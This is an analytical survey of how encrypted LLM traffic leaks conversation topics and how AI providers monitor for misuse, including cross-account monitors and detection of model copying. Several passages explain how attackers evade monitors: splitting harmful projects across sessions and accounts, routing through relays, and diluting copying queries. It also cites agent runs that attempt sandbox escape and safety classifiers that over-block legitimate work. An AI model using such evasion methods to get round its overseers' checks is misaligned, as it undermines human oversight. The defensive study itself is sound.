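TLS adds only a constant to the length of each message, so an observer can tell how long every message is. This reveals little about a reply sent in one piece, but most chatbot services stream their replies, sending tokens (words or parts of words) as soon as the model produces them so that the user can start reading. If each token travels separately, the observer can subtract the constant and get the length of every token. A reply that begins "There is a law" would give 5, 3, 2 and 4, with each space counted as part of the word after it. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, who trained a language model in 2024 to turn such sequences back into plausible sentences.

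Streaming also exposes two kinds of delay, which *Mirage* (2026) distinguishes. The time to first token depends mostly on how long the request waits in the queue and how long the model takes to process the prompt, while the gaps between later tokens depend mostly on how fast the model generates text.

The gaps between packets vary with the content because of speculative decoding, a common way to speed models up. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and drafting resumes from there, so predictable text arrives faster than surprising text. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) shows that timing alone can be used to tell medical conversations from coding ones, with a precision above 90% on open-source systems. The attacks revealed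 less on ChatGPT and Claude, but they could still distinguish between particular messages or identify the language the user was writing in.

### From packets to a guess

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The observer needs labelled examples, and can make them by sending known prompts to a model. A capture program records the time, size and direction of each packet. The observer then splits the recording into separate conversations, a step that Pouryousef and colleagues assume always succeeds.

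Next, software reduces each conversation to a list of statistics, called features. This study used 168, and the most useful described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets travelling in the same direction. Finally, a classifier learns which features go with which label. The study used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

The classifier correctly identified which of ten models had produced a reply 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It also told apart two models built on the same base model, so the traffic fingerprint is specific to the version in service. An observer would probably have to collect new examples whenever a provider updated its model. Small changes to a user's prompts also affect accuracy, which fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers added instructions around each prompt without changing what it asked for.

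A request's purpose is harder to recognise. The researchers wrote 60 prompts in six categories, including summarising, writing code and adversarial requests. Using only the traffic of the replies, the classifier put prompts it had not been trained on into the right category 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. It flagged 71% of the adversarial requests, and 66% of its flags were correct. The 66% depends on the share of adversarial requests, which was one in six in this test. The figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%, so if one request in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

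This experiment also favoured the observer because the researchers ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic at the user's end, before other networks could disturb its timing.

### Finding one topic in 10,000 conversations

Whisper Leak, which McDonald and Bar Or published in November 2025, tested commercial services. They put their 100 phrasings of the money-laundering question to 28 models, sending each phrasing 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. They added random spaces to make every prompt unique, so that stored answers would not distort the timing. They trained three types of classifier on the sequences of packet sizes and the time gaps between packets, and held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

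Each classifier's score is its precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Size usually mattered far more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5–20% recall, meaning that an observer would miss 80–95% of the money laundering conversations but flag no others.

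The experiment was too small to support this. The paper does not state how many background conversations were in the test set, but its results suggest a number. Four models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, which by Bayes' rule means a false-positive rate of about one in 2,350. A single false alarm would produce this rate if the researchers had tested on a fifth of the 11,716 background questions, or 2,343. A projected precision of 100% would then mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 conversations.

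By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 background conversations would produce 13 false alarms for an average of at most 0.2 true ones.

| Recall | Projected precision | Lowest precision consistent with 2,343 clean conversations | Clean conversations needed to show a precision of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.4% | 600,000 |
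| 10% | 100% | 0.8% | 300,000 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.5% | 150,000 |

Even if all 11,716 background questions had been in the test set, the lowest precision consistent with the results at 20% recall would be only 7%. Claude 3 Haiku's projected precision falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10% recall, and a single false alarm is enough to explain the drop.

The data are consistent with a true precision anywhere from about 1% to 100%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and their announcement describes the precision figures as projections limited by the volume and variety of the data. Variety matters because they chose the background questions at random, so few are likely to have concerned related subjects such as tax evasion. Replies on those subjects might look much more like replies about money laundering.

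The method has a short detection lag because the observer has the full sequence as soon as the reply ends, and a trained classifier can process it almost immediately.

### What providers and users can do about it

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect. Scores are on the same scale as before:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Score before | Score after |
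|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Packet injection doesn't slow the reply, but it doubles or triples the traffic. Batching tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested, but it is not a complete solution. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 99% against them.

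The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had responded with fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random text to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered.

Microsoft considers its fix good enough to remove the practical risk. This is plausible for rare topics, even though a score of 92.9% remains. In the main experiment, Microsoft's unprotected version of GPT-4o mini had a similar score, 93.4%, but its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%.

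Users can also protect themselves. McDonald and Bar Or recommend turning off streaming or using a virtual private network (VPN), which adds another layer of encryption. Their advice is meant for people discussing private matters, but it works equally well for people planning a crime, so observers who rely on traffic patterns are most likely to miss the most careful offenders.

### Telling agents apart

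Agents leave richer traffic patterns than chatbots because they search, run code and call other services between stretches of text. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an agent makes an image, a short text description comes first, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst when the agent retrieves pages and another when it summarises them.

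The AgentPrint system cuts the traffic into short time slices and records how many packets and how much data each slice contains. A neural network then matches these measurements to a known agent. The agents were specialised versions of ChatGPT that users had built for jobs such as medical diagnosis or literature searches. They all run at the same web address, so the destination does not show which one somebody is using.

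AgentPrint picked the correct agent from 50 candidates in 86.7% of cases. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866. When the test also included agents absent from AgentPrint's training data, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. A real observer would encounter far more unfamiliar agents than the test included, since more than 755,000 of these agents already existed in October 2024.

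The researchers also designed their prompts to make each agent do the task it specialises in. They note that an email-writing agent produces only generic traffic when it answers a casual health question. AgentPrint therefore recognises agents in typical use, but someone who uses an innocent-looking agent for an unusual purpose may leave no distinctive pattern.

Teams of agents also have recognisable traffic patterns, but these depend on how the team is organised. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams working on ten kinds of task. Some teams had a central planner, while in others every agent could talk to every other. A classifier recognised the task 83% of the time when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52% of the time when tested on the other one. An operator could switch arrangements for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection.

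### Recognising harmful agent runs

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the more important problem of whether an agent is doing something harmful. Its dataset covers 3,114 runs by coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Most of the runs were ordinary jobs, such as fixing bugs, answering questions and checking scientific claims. In the harmful runs, the agent wrote code for known attack techniques, tried to break out of a restricted environment, or attacked a deliberately vulnerable online shop.

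The researchers tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. All exceeded 90% accuracy, but seven caught fewer than half of the harmful runs. This is possible because the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 harmful ones. A program that labeled every run harmless would catch none of the harmful ones but still be right 189 times out of 209, an accuracy of 90.4%.

One of the methods, AWF, had an accuracy of 90.4%, the same as labeling every run harmless would give. It caught three of the 20 harmful runs, a recall of 15%, and wrongly flagged three harmless ones.

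The stronger methods could partly distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. Deep Fingerprinting, originally designed to identify the websites people visit over encrypted connections, caught 17 of the 20 harmful runs (85% recall) and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones (a 1.1% false-positive rate), so 17 of its 19 alarms were correct. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce roughly 124 false alarms for each true one, a precision of about 0.8%.

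Two false alarms are also too few for a close estimate of the false-positive rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.8%, so precision could be anywhere between 0.2% and 6%. Five other methods raised no false alarms, but they caught only 20–30% of the harmful runs. Because they were tested on only 189 harmless runs, their true false-positive rate could still be 1.6%.

The methods' success depended on whether the harm itself crossed the network. Four of them detected nearly all the attacks on the online shop but none of the malicious coding or the attempts to escape. Attacking a website involves scanning and unusual requests, which change the traffic. An agent writing malicious code exchanges text with a model, just as it does when writing any other code, and the difference is in the text, which is encrypted.

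A detected attack may be legitimate, because companies hire people to attack their websites and find weaknesses. An agent doing that work would probably produce much the same traffic as a criminal's agent. None of the 17 harmless tasks in the dataset was authorised security testing, so the results don't show whether any method could tell the two apart. Li and colleagues also split the runs of each task between the training and test sets. The classifiers were therefore tested on the same three harmful tasks they had been trained on, which a real attacker would have no reason to repeat.

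### Unsanctioned AI inside organisations

Employers often have the simpler aim of finding out whether staff are using AI tools the company has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI.

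The base rate is no longer an obstacle if 44% of employees break the rules. A detector with 85% recall and a 1.1% false-positive rate would then have a precision of about 98%. But most of the people it flagged would be trying to get their work done, so a flag would be weak evidence of dangerous use.

A company monitoring its network for AI use can see an encrypted connection, but not which program opened it. The connection may go to an intermediary that passes requests on to many different models, or to a server that an AI provider shares with unrelated businesses. The company cannot see a laptop outside the office network or a model that runs entirely on an employee's own machine.

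Watching how programs behave on the computer itself does not reliably distinguish AI agents from other software, because many ordinary tools for programmers and administrators also keep a connection open and run commands. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins", copies of their test agents that contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based on behaviour flagged every twin.

Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a Windows computer is contacting, what software is installed and how that software is configured. It detected each of 12 test agents in most of the five runs and flagged no twins. The test used only one workstation and nine harmless workloads, so it cannot establish a low false-positive rate.

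Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. For services on shared servers, it relies on the computer's temporary record of looked-up addresses, which lasts one to five minutes. A single scan found an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. The program scans every hour, so if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans would find the agent 96% of the time. However often it scans, the program misses agents that connect through an undeclared intermediary.

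### The privacy cost

The main objection to traffic analysis is that it also works on lawful conversations. McDonald and Bar Or warn that an oppressive government could use it to find people who ask about protests, banned books, elections or journalism. Zhang and colleagues add that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could reveal an illness. They also tried to infer occupations from which agents people used. The correct occupational group was among the system's top three guesses out of 12 in 73.9% of cases for simulated users in jobs where AI is most useful, and in 69.1% of cases for 49 real participants.

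Base rates strengthen this objection, because many private subjects are far more common than serious crimes. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is about an election, and that a classifier recognises 20% of these conversations. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.13%, the highest that fits the Whisper Leak data, 61% of its alarms would be correct. At the same error rates, only 1.5% would be correct for a subject that comes up in one conversation in 10,000. A government that wanted to intimidate people might also ignore errors that a fair investigator would have to take into account.

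The usual defence of monitoring metadata, that it is less intrusive than reading content, is sound when the observer wants to know something coarse, such as whether an agent is attacking a website. It is much weaker when the observer wants to infer the topic of a conversation, because more accurate inference comes closer to reading the content. Li and colleagues present their work as a way for organisations to audit agents without reading private material, though they acknowledge that others could use it to spy on people.

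It also matters whether people know they are being monitored. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector never to read content or block a program. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge. An internet provider can record packet sizes without telling anyone, and neither the customer nor the AI service can detect this.

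## How an AI service finds misuse in requests and accounts

The company that runs an AI service can read conversations whose content an internet provider can only guess at, so it can score each one for signs of misuse and refuse the worst. This works fairly well when a harmful project takes place entirely in one conversation. When the project is spread across several, the company has to combine evidence from them, which requires keeping records and working out which accounts are connected.

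### Scoring one conversation at a time

AI services usually look for misuse with a classifier, often a small language model trained for the purpose, that reads a conversation and scores how harmful it looks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its predecessor judged replies without seeing the requests, so attackers could disguise a harmful reply to look harmless on its own. The newer system judges each reply together with the request while the model is still writing, and can stop the reply partway.

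Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the system has two stages. The first stage uses very little compute to check all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. When Anthropic tried the system on live traffic in December 2025, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

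The 0.05% flag rate includes any correct flags, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher than that, which is far better than most laboratory results. But if one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a million queries would contain 100 attempts and produce 500 flags, so at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

The first stage reads the model's internal activity, so it is not strictly black-box. An earlier two-stage version used only text. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on that version, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the earlier rate, they would have expected to find 1.7 in the final version, so the difference is too small to show that it is harder to defeat. The clear gain from internal access was an eightfold reduction in computation.

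A misuse classifier with a low average rate of false alarms can have a high rate for some customers. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, developers and researchers found that an updated classifier blocked harmless work. Complaints can't show how common false alarms are, but a classifier that most customers never notice may still block a security tester's legitimate requests several times a day.

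Agents are harder to monitor because timing matters more. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 recorded sessions. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had a 95% chance of rating a session containing a harmful task split into parts as more suspicious than a harmless session, and a 99% chance for sessions hijacked by a planted instruction. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had a 52% chance on the hijacked sessions, where random guessing would give 50%. On the split-up tasks, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm after the first harmful step but before the agent completed its goal.

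### Why a scattered project escapes

A monitor that reads conversations one at a time can miss a harmful project split across many of them. Lowering its threshold enough to catch the pieces would also flag people who ask the same things for innocent reasons. A better classifier doesn't help either, because the evidence isn't in any single conversation.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much attackers gain by splitting up their requests. They ran automated attacks on nine models and counted an attack as successful if it achieved at least half of its goal. The success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything at once, 26% when the attacker spread the requests over one conversation, and 37.4% when the attacker used separate conversations. The models also refused less often when the requests were split up. But two of the nine models were no more vulnerable when the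 attacker used separate conversations.

Brown and colleagues found a larger gap in detection. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed in one conversation but only 20% of those spread across accounts. Real attackers have also split up attacks this way, including in an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 by combining evidence from separate sessions.

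### Adding up evidence within an account

The simplest remedy is to judge the whole account instead of a single conversation. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that reviews up to 400 requests from one user, selects the 30 most suspicious and has a language model judge them together. With a large model, the monitor had an 86% chance of rating a harmful user as more suspicious than a harmless one, compared with 71% when the same model judged single requests. With a smaller model trained to recognise these attacks, judging requests together raised that chance only from 76% to 79%.

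The test was hard because even the harmless requests came from a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Ordinary customers would be easier to tell apart from attackers. But when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's history, the false-positive rate rose considerably for every classifier. According to the paper, scattered attacks can still often get past this kind of monitor.

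Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts decide in advance what a person would need for each kind of attack. After every conversation, a language model reads the service's replies and ticks off any listed items they supplied. Ticks are permanent, so harmless conversations can't dilute them, and supplying the same item again adds nothing. Magnet flags a user whose ticks cover a large enough share of the items needed for any one attack.

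Magnet caught 75.0% of attackers, while judging each conversation separately caught 44.6%. It also raised more false alarms. The published percentages fit a test with 168 attackers and 168 harmless users, in which Magnet wrongly flagged six harmless users and the separate judgements flagged three, giving false-positive rates of 3.6% and 1.8%. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, Magnet would raise about 480 false alarms for each attacker it caught, and the separate judgements about 400. Adding up the evidence therefore finds many more attackers but does not improve precision.

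Because ticks are permanent, they can build up on an innocent customer's checklist, so a busy programmer might eventually set off an alarm. Magnet also cannot detect an attack that the experts have not listed.

A language model may detect misuse spread across sessions better when it reads a selection of the messages rather than all of them. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested Claude models as monitors on two sets of 54 scenarios. A monitor that received every message in order and one that judged each session separately both lost about half their recall when the evidence lay only across sessions. The messages fitted easily within the model's input limit, so the difficulty was in picking out the relevant ones. A monitor that kept only the 50 most significant messages lost much less recall. The result is tentative because the test used few scenarios and only one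 family of models, but it agrees with the gain from keeping 30 requests in the 2025 benchmark.

### Comparing accounts

An account-level monitor fails if the attacker uses several accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 groups requests by content, whichever account they came from. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them for suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
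2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar earlier requests. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
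4. The monitor removes duplicates from the cluster, ranks what is left by suspiciousness and adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total crosses a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Adding the scores in step 4 allows weak evidence from separate requests to trigger a review. Suppose an ordinary monitor refuses requests scoring above 0.8, and a cluster goes to review when its five highest scores total more than 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, would all pass the ordinary monitor, but their total of 2.25 would trigger a review. A review also requires several requests above a minimum score, so that one very suspicious request can't trigger it alone. The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern across sessions than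 to repetition within one.

Clusters keep the amount of computation manageable. Comparing two embeddings of d numbers takes about d multiplications, so comparing a new request with all N earlier ones takes about d × N, and comparing it with M cluster centres takes about d × M. If a service has a million earlier requests in 1,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing a new request with the cluster centres takes a million multiplications, while comparing it with every earlier request takes a billion. Regrouping all the requests from scratch each time would take on the order of d × N², or a million billion.

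The total cost of handling a request is roughly

S + (d × M + M log M) + q × C

The monitor spends time on a first score, on sorting the clusters by similarity, and on a final review if the request is sent to one. Sorting M clusters takes time proportional to M log M. Very few requests go to review, so about 99% took hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

### What the cross-account monitor caught

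The researchers tested the monitor on 50 automated attacks, each aimed at completing a hacking-competition task. They hid the attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web chatbots, and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The ordinary monitor used the same language model but judged one conversation at a time.

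| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor did somewhat better at both ratios. At 100 to one and equal false-positive rates, it caught about 33 of the 50 campaigns, while the ordinary monitor caught 27 or 28. Repeating the test with new background traffic doesn't add attacks to the sample, so the evidence for this advantage is still a difference of about five campaigns.

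At more sensitive settings, the cross-account monitor also wrongly refuses fewer harmless conversations than the ordinary monitor. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. To catch 85% of campaigns in a stream of that size, the cross-account monitor would wrongly refuse about 1,170 harmless conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the ordinary monitor.

Even at the lower rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. If it also refused all 272 harmful conversations, only 40% of its refusals would be correct.

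A real service probably has a much higher ratio of harmless to harmful conversations. At 10,000 to one, there would be 2.72 million harmless conversations alongside the same 272 harmful ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would then cause about 40,000 wrongful refusals, and at most 0.7% of refusals would be correct. Limiting wrongful refusals to 400 would require a false-positive rate of 0.0147%, less than a third of the share of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged in live traffic.

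Recall would probably fall as well. At ten to one, the monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns with a false-positive rate of about 3%, but at 100 to one it caught 85.0% with a false-positive rate of 4.30%. This is probably because more harmless requests fall into the same clusters as harmful ones and draw the reviewing model's attention away from them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and that it works best when the service can first filter out most of that traffic. A service might, for example, apply the monitor only to requests that involve computer security.

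The cross-account monitor was also faster. At a ratio of 100 to one, its 99th-percentile detection lag was 25.4 harmful steps in its more sensitive setting, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor in a setting that caught 68.3% of campaigns. These figures include missed campaigns. The cross-account monitor missed 15%, so its slowest 1% may consist largely of attacks it never caught.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

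Brown and colleagues then had six people spend two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. The testers could see its scores and clusters, which a real attacker could not. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names.

The researchers found two faults in the monitor. It sometimes put related requests in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and it kept ambiguous requests in the clusters for too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several related clusters at once and to rank the stored requests by suspiciousness. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split up a task within one conversation.

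The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safeguards, although the researchers had not designed it to do so. People who write jailbreaks tend to try variants of the same prompt, often from new accounts, and the variants collect in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, more text soon stopped improving detection.

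These results are more encouraging than the 2025 benchmark's, where attackers could often defeat the account-level monitor. The two studies are hard to compare, because one used hacking tasks and the other biology questions. The 2026 paper still concludes that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

### Keeping the evidence

A monitor can only compare requests that the service has kept. Anthropic says it retains data from its most capable models because some attacks are visible only across multiple requests. Its example is a jailbreak attempt that uses hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Stored requests can also reveal customers who query a model in bulk to copy it.

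Many businesses object to this data retention. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the 30-day requirement less than three months after introducing it. Anthropic still calls for safeguards that work over "a retained window of usage data" for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which date from November 2026. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data on cloud systems they control.

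A limited window also helps people who work slowly, because a 30-day record never holds more than about a third of a project carried out steadily over three months.

### Resellers and shared accounts

Account-level monitoring assumes that each account belongs to one person or organisation, but this assumption fails with resellers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 relays, which are businesses that forward customers' requests to an AI provider and return the answers. Customers use relays because they may be cheaper, accept more convenient payment, or offer models unavailable in the customer's region.

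When a relay sends its customers' requests through its own account, the provider may know nothing about those customers. If 1,000 people share the account, an account-level monitor will combine their requests and may find a dangerous combination that no single person assembled. Closing the account would cut off all 1,000. A relay can also split one customer's requests among several providers, so that no provider has the whole record. Companies and families that share a login also mix different people's requests, on a smaller scale.

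A relay can also change the text of a request, because the request is encrypted on its way to and from the relay but decrypted at the relay itself. For identical requests, five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added text or counted tokens differently. If the relays did add text, the provider's monitor was checking text that the customer had not written.

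Some requests sent through relays may never reach the provider. In a test of 20 relays, answers from seven of the ten cheaper ones and two of the other ten differed noticeably from those of the official models. These relays may have used another model, but changed settings or stored answers could also explain the difference. The 20 relays were not a random sample, and when the researchers tested again 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model changed from normal to suspicious or back.

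Using a reseller is weak evidence of bad intent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found the addresses of 17 unofficial services in 187 research papers, many of them from places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Eleven of the services ran on freely available software for pooling and redistributing access to models, so setting one up takes little technical skill.

The cross-account monitor handles relays better because it groups requests by content. It can refuse a harmful request without identifying the sender, but the sender can then try again elsewhere.

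### What identity checks restore

Isak and Dressman suggest that services can also link accounts by payment details, devices and internet addresses, which are harder to get in large numbers than user names. A relay hides most of these too, because the provider sees only the relay's payment card and servers.

Anthropic has started asking some customers to prove who they are. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* dates the first checks on consumer accounts to April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and photographs.

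The most thorough checks apply to people who do security work, whose ordinary requests resemble an attacker's. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards for customers who pass the checks, and it has three levels of access. Individuals can get only the lowest level, which covers defensive work. A company that wants to carry out authorised attacks must supply evidence such as professional accreditation, and may give access to at most 75 people, or 25 for work on the most critical systems.

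Relaxing the safeguards would be risky if approved customers could pass on their access, so the programme also restricts sharing. Customers must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the service, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. Customers need separate approval to use their access to serve outside clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those clients write their own prompts. Participants must also let Anthropic keep their data unless they have an exemption.

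These checks restore some of the information that market regulators get from brokers, who know their clients' legal identities. Investigators have a name to start from, and a banned customer needs another person's documents to return. Brown and colleagues made a similar case in their 2025 benchmark, citing the identity rules that banks must follow. They argued that switching accounts already requires time and payment details from an attacker, and may itself look unusual.

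An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A criminal can borrow or steal a verified account, and a verified company may have an employee with bad intentions. Anthropic's lowest level of security access has no default limit on the number of users in an organisation, so investigators responding to an alarm there may be able to identify the company but not the employee responsible.

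## How attempts to copy a model show up in its traffic

Some customers of an AI service try to copy its abilities by collecting large numbers of its replies and training their own model on them, a process known as distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that distils a model without permission gains capabilities covertly. Outsiders cannot see the training on the rival's computers, but the replies have to come from the copied service, which can record every request.

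A single request meant to help copy a model can look ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the usual methods in its *Issue Brief* (2026), such as asking a model to write out its reasoning or to grade another model's answers. All of these methods also have harmless uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any analyst might send such a prompt, so it is suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

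### Comparing a batch of queries with past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that judges queries in batches, or windows, of 1,500. It turns each query into an embedding and compares the window with an equally large random sample of past harmless queries. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two sets of data are. If x₁ to xₘ are the incoming embeddings and y₁ to yₙ the past ones,

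MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here k measures the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity between two incoming queries, which is high when the window is repetitive. The second is the same average for past queries. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between an incoming query and a past one. If the incoming and past queries come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the total is close to zero. If the averages were 0.5 among incoming queries, 0.3 among past ones and 0.3 between the two sets, the total would be 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2.

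The detector sets its alarm threshold using only harmless queries, so it needs no examples of copying. It compares 1,000 pairs of random samples of these queries and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. This should produce a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the actual rate was 0.3%, probably because each incoming window's score is an average over 20 harmless samples and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When the researchers used only one sample per window, the rate was 5.3%.

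| Copying queries in the window | Share of the window | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 59.0% |
| 150 | 10% | 93.7% |
| 375 | 25% | 100% |
| 750 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 100% |

These figures are averages over 14 pairings of a set of copying queries with a set of harmless ones. One of the six rival methods caught more of the 5% windows (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows.

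The false-positive rate applies to windows, not queries. A service that received 150 million queries a day would have 100,000 windows and about 300 false alarms a day. That is roughly twice as many alerts as ASIC's analysts cleared per working day. If ten of the windows consisted of copying, about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

Detection could be fast if the copier's queries arrived together. A window of 1,500 queries would cover about 1% of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure, which had about 150,000 exchanges.

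### Dilution and contaminated records

Detection drops sharply when copying makes up a small share of the window, because the expected score is proportional to the square of that share. Compared with a window that contains only copying, the expected score is a sixteenth at 25% copying, a hundredth at 10%, and a four-hundredth at 5%. Larger windows help because random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to their size. On five of the pairings, detection of 5% copying rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. So if a copier halves their share of the traffic, the service needs windows about four times as large to compensate.

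The averages also hide poor results in two of the 14 pairings of copying and harmless queries. When copying made up a tenth of the window, the detector caught at least 99% of windows in 12 pairings, but only 61% and 51% in the other two, where the copier's queries came from Wikipedia text and the harmless ones were questions about Wikipedia articles. When copying made up a twentieth of the window, the detector caught 4% of windows in each of those two pairings.

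The method also assumes that the past traffic was harmless. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding copying queries to the reference data:

| Copying in the reference data | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% copying flagged | Windows with 10% copying flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

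The detector's score depends on the difference between the share of copying traffic in the window being tested and the share in the reference data. If 5% of the reference data is copying traffic, the detector flags a window with no copying about as often as it would flag a window with 5% copying against clean reference data. A window that also contains 5% copying looks normal. If a service misses a long copying campaign and that traffic enters its reference data, its detector may therefore treat the campaign as normal.

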